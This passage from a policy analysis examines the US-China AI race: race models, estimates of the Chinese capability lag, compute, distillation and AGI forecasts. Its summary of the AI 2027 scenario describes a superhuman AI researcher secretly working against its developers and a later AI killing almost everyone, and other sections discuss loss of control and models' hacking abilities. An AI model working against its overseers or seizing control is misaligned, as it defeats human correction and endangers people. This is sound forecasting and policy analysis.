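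Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds the spread of ideas from the leader to the follower. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. While the follower keeps racing, some safety rules lower the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raise the world's overall risk. These rules slow the leader late in development, which lets the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. Gan takes the six- and 12-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of China's position.

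### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the usual assumptions behind a US race to superintelligence should expect that race to be extremely dangerous. People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand what is at stake and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue from them.

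**War.** If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would have a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. The United States would struggle to prevent this through secrecy, because rivals in the race would already understand what it was building, and the data centres would be very hard to hide. Its rivals might hold off if they expected to win, but they would expect that only if the race were very close, which would leave no time to spare for safety. Securing the model's weights would stop rivals from keeping up by stealing them, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

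**Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat every army could also destroy its own builders if they lost control of it. A country would need very rapid progress to gain a decisive advantage, since other countries would otherwise have time to catch up or intervene. That pace would leave researchers little time to learn how to control each new system.

**Concentration of power.** The company or agency that controlled the AI would have the same advantage over Americans as over foreigners, so an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy that the racers wanted to protect.

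Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt. In their example, a state gets 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Even quite unreliable inspections could then give it enough confidence to hold back. But this depends heavily on the payoff for joint restraint. If that were 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be more than one half.

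The simplest objection to the argument is that a state may have other reasons to race, such as the commercial ones behind the Trump administration's strategy. Katzke and Futerman accept that most American politicians seek a general technological lead. *Against racing to AGI* also casts doubt on whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Without that advantage, much of the danger of a preventive attack would disappear, but the main reason to race would disappear too.

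Katzke and Futerman say there is no reason to race against a country that doesn't understand superintelligence. A second reply is that a government might race now because it expects its rival to understand later, as Aschenbrenner expects of China. It could hope to finish before the rival is ready to compete or attack. This is risky because the rival may notice sooner than expected, and the American government's loud talk of a race makes that more likely.

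A government could also recognize all the dangers and still decide to build a superintelligence, as one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, it will build. A verified agreement would change that decision only if it cut the 20% to below 10%.

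The most serious difficulty is that a state might prefer winning alone to joint restraint. If its leaders want dominance and are confident that they can control the AI, the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman avoid this by assuming that states want only security. That assumption is reasonable for testing the argument of people who say they would race only in self-defence, but it is less reliable for predicting what two governments would do if one thought it was about to win.

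### What happens if the assumptions change?

In some models, racing is inevitable because they leave out the risk of disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. Since safety work slows progress, both countries reduce it to the minimum. This result shows little about rivalry, because they would do the same if the coefficient were zero. The formula counts only capability and gives no weight to avoiding a catastrophe.

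Even models that include a disaster usually assume that safety only slows a team down. But commercial developers also need their products to work. A commenter on the forum post *AI arms race* raised this objection to Armstrong and colleagues' model, noting that AI needs some kinds of safety to be effective at all. To adapt the model, suppose safety brings in customers, and the revenue lets a team recover a share *k* of the speed it gave up. The leader can then choose a safety level of *Δ*/(*e*(1 − *k*)). With a lead *Δ* of 0.2 and enmity *e* of 1, recovering half the speed cuts the risk from 80% to 60%, and recovering four-fifths cuts it to zero.

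*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a market where customers punish carelessness. Two teams divide the market in proportion to their speed, but a team that skips precautions earns nothing if customers find out. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast as its rival, it gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. Ignoring what the precautions cost, skipping them is unprofitable once the chance of exposure is more than one in six, though a large enough prize for winning the race could still make it worthwhile. Customers reward only the safety they can see. A bank will drop a model that leaks account numbers, but it can't easily tell whether a model would resist shutdown.

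Customers' influence may also fade as AGI gets closer. In a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries choose again every round and earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. In the earlier example, a country that accelerates against a careful rival gains 1.6 and loses 1 to the danger, so it ends up 0.6 better off. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development needs to earn only 0.07 more per round to cancel this advantage. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 0.6 more.

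Most of these models also assume a single race. With several races, losing one would matter less, but each would bring a new chance of disaster. The table below applies Armstrong and colleagues' formula to a leader that is ahead by 0.2 in each race. It assumes that total enmity is fixed and spread evenly over the races, that the teams treat each race separately, and that a disaster in any race is final.

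| Finish lines | Enmity in each race | Risk in each race | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 60% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 40% | 78% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 20% | 59% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

Splitting one race into two slightly increases the danger here, while splitting it into five removes it. The lack of a single finish line in AI therefore removes the danger only if the stakes at each stage are low enough for the leader to take proper precautions.

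*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms keep earning profits until a disaster ends both, and the danger grows as their technology outpaces safety. If the danger is low, the firms race for ever. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable outcomes. Faster progress in safety favours restraint but doesn't guarantee it. Unlike in Tan's model, a shared disaster can deter the firms, because a firm that falls behind still has profits to lose.

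Finally, most models of the US-China race treat each country as a single actor. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, which leaves out the race among the companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories with no foreign rival. In the model, they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the risk would be about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so they aren't evidence that companies will go this fast, but the model shows how commercial competition could produce a dangerous race even without rivalry between states. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would do little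 to reduce that danger unless it also limited their companies.

A government could reduce the number of competitors by merging its laboratories into a national project, but foreign governments would probably find such a project more threatening than several private companies. These effects could nearly cancel out in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. When everyone's capability is public, five teams with enmity of 0.5 face a 45% risk of disaster, and two teams with enmity of 1 face a 42% risk.

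## How far behind the American frontier are Chinese models?

Estimates from the second half of 2026 put Chinese models between a few weeks and about a year behind the American frontier. The estimates differ mainly because people use different tests, and partly because they define a lead differently. In July 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first in one ranking, trailed by a month or two in another, and did worse at hard mathematics than an American model from December 2025.

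### Measuring a lead in months

The usual method is to take the best Chinese model, find the date when an American model first did equally well, and count the months between them. This is awkward when the two models have taken different benchmarks, or standard tests. The research organisation Epoch AI gets round the problem by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which puts models and benchmarks on a single scale:

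expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A statistical fit finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best match all the known scores.

On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had since January trailed closed ones by four months, or 8 points on the index.

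The four-month figure is the age of the American model that the follower has just matched, and catching up with the current leader could take longer. Eight points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) fitted a trend of 13.8 points a year to Moonshot's models. At that rate, gaining eight points would take about seven months.

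The two kinds of gap differ widely for Kimi K3. scaling01 gives it a preliminary ECI of 155.5, between the scores of two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. Compared with Epoch AI's scores for American models, the low end of the 90% confidence interval (153.9) corresponds to a lag of about seven months and the high end (158.2) to about three. But Anthropic had announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, with an estimated ECI of 161. On scaling01's trend line, Chinese models reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. A government that wants to know how long a rival will take to match today's best American model needs the 11-month figure, although it is a forecast and the first gap is closer to a measurement.

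### How the choice of test changes the answer

Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. None tested cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or serious mathematics. A company that picks its own benchmarks tends to pick ones its model does well on, and it may also have trained the model for them.

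Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, between two Anthropic models that were 37 and 49 days old, a lag of less than two months. However, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the company's index. scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. Chinese developers have probably concentrated on what customers pay for, so Kimi K3 may be close to the frontier in coding but much further behind in mathematics.

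Rankings based on users' preferences also may not reflect flaws that are hard to see. On the website Arena, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the one they prefer. Kimi K3 came first in Arena's web-design ranking, ahead of Fable 5. Voters can easily see whether a page looks good, but they may not notice a subtle security hole in its code.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret than months. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index, which takes its figure from Arena's ratings. The top ratings are around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, and under the standard rating formula the higher-rated model would win about 56% of votes. But the ratings have no natural zero, so the percentage depends on where Arena starts its scale. If Arena added 1,000 points to every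 model's rating, the gap would fall to about 1.6%, even though the votes would be the same.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a market research group, found a gap of 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the gap was down to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Chinese models were therefore improving relative to American ones on the tests used, but 3% can still be a large difference near the top of a scale, where a model that gets 94% of questions right makes twice as many mistakes as one that gets 97%.

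Release dates also leave out models that companies have but don't sell. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back stronger models in July because of legal uncertainty, and that more thorough safety testing in America could add another month to the true lead. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so nobody outside the companies can say how much unreleased models change the gap.

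Many of the best estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. For example, the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, put leading open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones. In spring 2026 this distinction made little difference, because the leading open-weight models were Chinese and did at least as well as China's closed models. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 2.5 points higher on the ECI than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus. If Chinese companies start keeping their best models closed, the open-weight gap will overstate how far behind China is.

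### What government testers found

Government institutes can run tests that developers haven't seen. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed ones. It used two kinds of test:

- **Narrow tasks.** There were 70 separate problems, such as finding a flaw in a program, and each model had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.
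- **A simulated attack.** Models had to break through a company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not itself been at the frontier.

AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months, compared with six to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. It considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had few of them and a model may get stuck because it plans poorly, even if it knows how to hack. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

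The American models that GLM-5.2 matched came out by February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and it warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. Kimi K3 was an early test of this. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models:

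| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the simulated attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks | – | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |
| Browser flaws used to take full control | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

The institutes did not give Kimi K3's lag in months, and its overall cyber score rests on only one benchmark. They turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability. An ordinary customer would face those safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The practical gap for an attacker may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

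### How Chinese companies keep up with less compute

The gap in training compute is much wider than the gap in ability. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. It estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. That is about 11 times as many, yet the two models score less than 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5, though Epoch AI estimates that its training took 86 times as many operations. Epoch AI labels both American estimates speculative.

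Part of the explanation is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same ability from less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the most efficient models to reach each level between 2023 and 2025, and gets a fall of 16 to 60 times a year. It also cites an older estimate of threefold. If a follower can use the same methods as the leader, the delay in years is the logarithm of the compute ratio divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement:

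| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay with a fifth of the compute | Delay with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 18 months | 25 months |
| 6 times | 11 months | 15 months |
| 16 times | 7 months | 10 months |
| 60 times | 5 months | 7 months |

The faster rates fit the observed lag better. But a model trained on a stronger model's answers would also look very efficient in these data, since nobody counts the compute used to train the stronger model. MIRI's estimate may therefore reflect some distillation as well as better algorithms.

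Followers also learn from what leaders publish, and even from what they demonstrate without publishing. Knowing that an approach works saves a follower from spending compute on approaches that don't. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but didn't publish the method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did something similar.

The most direct statement from inside an American laboratory is by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new records. Kaplan added that public estimates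 of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high. If outsiders have made the same mistake about other American companies, Chinese training runs are closer in size to American ones than they appear, and less algorithmic progress is needed to explain the small gap.

Some of the improvement comes after pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns to predict text. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. A laboratory that can't afford a larger pretraining run could still improve its models this way.

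Chip controls could still slow Chinese research, even if a final training run is affordable. Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In that model, a company with the same labour but a tenth of the research compute would progress about 35% as fast, though nobody has measured the exponents precisely. If their own research slowed, Chinese companies would depend more on methods discovered elsewhere, and American companies publish fewer of those than they used to.

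### Bought, rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies have had access to more American chips than their small licensed orders of H200s suggest. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, says other chips are smuggled into China or rented in data centres just outside it. For example, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia.

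China's own chips are a partial substitute for American ones. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese chips often use different software, so developers spend extra time adapting their models to each type of chip. The country's total computing capacity therefore overstates what a single laboratory can use.

### How much does distillation explain?

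In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek had said that it did not deliberately train its V3 model on OpenAI's outputs, although web pages in its data contained some.

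Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check their account records. Even if Anthropic's numbers are accurate, they aren't evidence that the amount of copying determines which companies do well. MiniMax held almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but China Daily places DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai near the top of global rankings, and not MiniMax. Anthropic may also have missed some exchanges.

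If Moonshot's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), they totaled about 7 billion. That is too few to replace pretraining, which uses trillions, but it would be a large amount of high-quality material for the later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent improvement in models.

scaling01 looked for a trace of distillation in the speed of Chinese progress. On Artificial Analysis's index, Chinese laboratories had been improving faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation would explain this, but so would several other things, for example training aimed at well-known tests, or the fact that following is easier than leading. scaling01 concludes only that distillation accounts for some of the gains. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it may also explain Kimi K3's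 poor results in hacking. This is plausible, because American companies try to block answers about attacks, which would leave a copier with few examples to learn from.

A delay at Z.ai is better evidence of reliance on distillation. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that American companies' more effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If this single anonymous source is right, a leading Chinese laboratory had relied on the outputs of American models so heavily that losing them helped delay a product.

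### The restrictions of November 2026

The US rule on remote access to chips took effect while American laboratories were also tightening their defences. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* said both targeted tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. According to The Business Times, the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

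Slower releases would widen the lead even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. With a release every six months, a company's newest model is three months old on average, and with a release every 12 months it is six months old. The longer gap alone would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag.

Commentators have made predictions of about that size. Parekh expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end. Neither is a measurement of released models. Chinese companies are also adapting. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three times its size, but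 this claim needs independent testing.

A few weeks earlier, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University had told China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, that the gap was two to three months. That estimate is credible for everyday uses such as coding, but too low for other abilities.

### The range for each type of capability

The most detailed evidence is from July 2026, before the new restrictions. The last row below is a forecast from the trend at that time, so losing chips or access to American models would probably make the lag longer than forecast.

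| Capability | Chinese lag | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Web design, judged by users | None | Kimi K3 first on Arena |
| Everyday coding and agentic work | 1 to 3 months | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index |
| General ability | 3 to 7 months | Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score |
| Hacking | 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2; not measured in months for Kimi K3 | AISI; UK AISI and CAISI |
| Very difficult mathematics | More than 7 months | Kimi K3 on FrontierMath |
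| Matching the best American model of April 2026 | 9 to 14 months | scaling01's trend for Chinese models |

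## What do AGI forecasts add to the case for racing?

A lead of four to seven months could matter far more in AI, if AGI is near, than in most industries, where it would bring little more than some extra sales. People who want the United States to race usually argue that AGI is only a year or two away, that it will then make AI research much faster, and that the country a few months ahead at that point will gain a permanent advantage. On that timeline, there would be no time for regulation, which governments take years to write and enforce.

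This argument depends on four separate claims:

| Claim | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| **Date:** AGI will arrive within a few years | Today's lead says little about who will be ahead when AGI does arrive, and there is time to regulate |
| **Speed-up:** AI will make AI research much faster | The follower reaches each level a few months after the leader, much as it does now |
| **Decisive advantage:** a large technical lead gives lasting power over the rival | The leader has better AI, but the rival can still defend itself and catch up later |
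| **Rival's position:** the rival is close behind and will keep going | A distant or uninterested rival leaves the leader time to be careful |

AGI forecasts mostly estimate when AGI will arrive, and some also estimate how much AI progress will speed up. They contain much less evidence about military power or China, so a forecast that AGI will arrive soon can be correct without justifying a race.

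The predicted speed-up in AI research makes a lead of a few months look important. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months. If a follower stayed six months behind the leader while research became ten times as fast, those six months would contain five years of progress at the old pace. The leader would have half a year to use that advantage before the follower reached the same level, but might have much less if the follower could steal its model.

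### From "Situational Awareness" to "AI 2027"

Leopold Aschenbrenner popularized the argument in June 2024 with his essay "Situational Awareness". He extrapolated the gains in computing power and algorithms that had led from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and concluded that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He argued that millions of copies could then do a decade of algorithmic research in a year or less. He thought American laboratories were barely protecting their secrets from Chinese spies, and he expected the US government to be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

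Aschenbrenner also argued for a large lead on safety grounds. With a lead of a year or two, the United States could use some of that time to make the AI safe, which it couldn't do with a lead of only a month or two. So even he did not want the country to go as fast as possible at every stage.

His prediction that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 has held up well, at least for work with checkable answers. The government project he predicted has not appeared, but the date he gave for it has not passed.

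Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, turned similar ideas into a detailed story. They published it in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent:

1. In 2026 China, which is short of chips, concentrates its new ones in a single development zone with about a tenth of the world's AI compute.
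2. In early 2027 OpenBrain automates much of its coding. It keeps its best model, Agent-2, for its own research, and China steals the weights.
3. In July 2027 other American companies come close to OpenBrain's earlier models, and it responds by releasing a smaller version of its newer Agent-3.
4. Later that year OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, is working against them. DeepCent is about two months behind, and an oversight committee must decide whether to go on.

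In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. American and Chinese superintelligences eventually make a deal, and in 2030 the resulting AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside experts and replaces it with models that are easier to understand. To keep the US lead during this work, the government gives OpenBrain computing power that belonged to other American companies.

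The two endings of *AI 2027* start from the same narrow lead and the same evidence, so the lead does not settle what the committee should do. *AI 2027* also describes OpenBrain as in "twin arms races", against China and against its American competitors. The race with China gives OpenBrain a reason to keep Agent-2 secret, while competition at home pushes it to sell a product and prompts the public release in July.

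### Which predictions held?

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario. In February 2026, they found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July when they had more data. The leading company's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the 85% they had expected. They also found that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had predicted, mainly because they had overestimated how much it was helping at the start.

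It is less clear that AI 2027 was right about China. It predicted that China would concentrate its chips in one zone in 2026, but no comparable project has come to light. It sets the theft of Agent-2 in 2027, so nobody can check that prediction yet.

The scenario put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. That range fits recent estimates for China, but it overstated the gap between the leading American companies. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, describes a world in which two American competitors are only one month behind. If that is closer to the truth, the leading company would have little time to be careful even if China were years behind.

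The group also predicted that America would stay ahead of China in the near future, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging And AMA* lists a post explaining why.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, uses a forecast of "transformative AI" by 2028 to argue for particular American policies. The company compares this AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre and describes two possible outcomes for 2028.

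In one scenario, Washington has tightened its chip controls, made distillation harder and promoted American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not get the abilities of a 2028 breakthrough until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. Anthropic says the chance to "lock in" the larger lead may be brief, and that 2026 may prove to be the "breakaway opportunity".

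Anthropic gives two main reasons why a lead of a few months would not be enough. First, a government could use some new abilities within weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Beijing could have used it to find weaknesses in American infrastructure before anyone had fixed them. Second, Anthropic thinks a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate. A large lead should therefore make American companies more careful, though in some theoretical models of races it makes the side that is behind more reckless.

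Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures compare the two companies' output, not the compute available to American and Chinese developers, and Anthropic itself stresses that Chinese developers also smuggle and rent American chips. It cites another estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if Washington tightened its controls.

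The claim that 11 times the compute would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months is plausible, but it depends heavily on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls, which nobody knows well. The claim holds if that requirement falls by a factor of between 3.3 and 11 a year and China's only disadvantage is its lack of compute. Epoch AI estimates a sixfold yearly fall, which would give a lead of about 16 months. MIRI's much faster estimates would give a lead of only seven to ten months.

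Anthropic wrote in May that most gains in AI capabilities had historically come from using more compute, while Anthropic's Kaplan said in a December statement that algorithms had contributed more in recent years. The two claims cover different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict. But if algorithms now matter more than the size of a training run, keeping them secret could be as important as keeping chips out of China.

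The company would benefit from what it recommends. It sells closed models that compete with cheap Chinese ones, and it wants Congress to make unauthorised distillation clearly illegal and the government to promote American AI abroad. This doesn't make its claims false, but it is a reason to check which possibilities it left out. The company describes no scenario in which Washington tightens the rules and China keeps up anyway, or in which both countries agree to slow down. If transformative AI took until 2035, China would have nine years to improve its chip industry, and a lead gained in 2026 might not last.

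### How soon do forecasters expect AGI?

Many forecasts became much shorter in autumn 2026. The most detailed is by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported a similar change by Sentinel, another forecasting group. Two of Google DeepMind's founders, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, have also given dates, as Digg and *The Free Press Journal* reported. They are not all predicting the same thing:

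| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI": can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can | About 65% chance before 2028 |
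| Demis Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |

Legg's standard is much lower than that of Hassabis, who has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. An AI could meet Legg's definition and still be unable to give any country a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development very much.

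The group's estimates have moved in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they thought the chance was 50%) were later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was 2029. In April it moved to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little. The sharp move to 2027 followed less than three months later.

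The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined score since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. METR's central estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how difficult the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

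METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The AI Futures Project's figure of a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI follows from that guess, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's own model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers go faster. Competition has therefore made it harder for the public, and probably for foreign governments, to judge how fast AI is improving.

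Even so, recent experience is a reason to take the short forecasts seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people, including AI experts and successful forecasters of world events, had expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

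### Does faster AI research lead to a decisive advantage?

Automating AI research would not necessarily lead straight to superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. One objection to continued acceleration is that more AI researchers would need more compute for their experiments. Davidson thinks the speed-up so far rules out the strongest version of this objection, but that a compute shortage could still slow research later.

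Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, also argues that an AI that was superhuman at AI research, where METR studied progress, might still need data from other fields before it could beat experts at everything. It might design better models very quickly, for example, but learn much more slowly about running a factory or commanding a fleet. On this view, the AI Futures Project could be right about automated researchers in 2027 but wrong about what they will achieve that year.

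Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's growing supply of compute for experiments explains part of the acceleration. That would make the short forecasts less convincing, because less of the acceleration would be due to AI. But it would support the claim that America can keep its lead, since Chinese companies have less compute for experiments and would struggle to speed up in the same way.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more worried. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But METR could observe only the present, and Davidson is concerned about a later shortage.

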